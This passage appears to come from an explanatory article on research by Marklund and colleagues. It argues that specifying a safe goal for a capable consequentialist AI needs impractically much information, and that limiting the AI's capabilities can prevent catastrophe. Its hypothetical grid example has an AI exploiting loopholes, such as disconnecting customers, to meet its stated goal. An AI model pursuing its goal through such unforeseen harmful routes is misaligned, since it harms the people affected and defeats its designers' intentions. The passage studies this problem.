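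Marklund and colleagues also study how much information a designer would have to give the agent to make its goal safe, measured by the mutual information between the stated goal and the true one. A designer who sends a message of k bits can convey at most k bits about her wishes. Developers often teach an AI what people want by showing someone two answers and asking which is better. Each choice gives at most one bit, so if a safe goal required a billion bits, they would need at least a billion choices. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the information needed is impractically large for almost any consequentialist goal if the agent is capable enough.

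The result assumes that the goal stays fixed, but real developers can correct a goal if they notice the problem in time. It also doesn't cover goals defined by the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do. But people want very capable AI partly because it could do things that nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer, and for those tasks there are no human actions to imitate.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and leads to valuable results. In the grid example, the company could do this by denying the AI access to the controls that disconnect customers. A perfect planner would then choose the best remaining plan on the list, which is to replace the cables, unless it found another loophole that nobody at the company had thought of.
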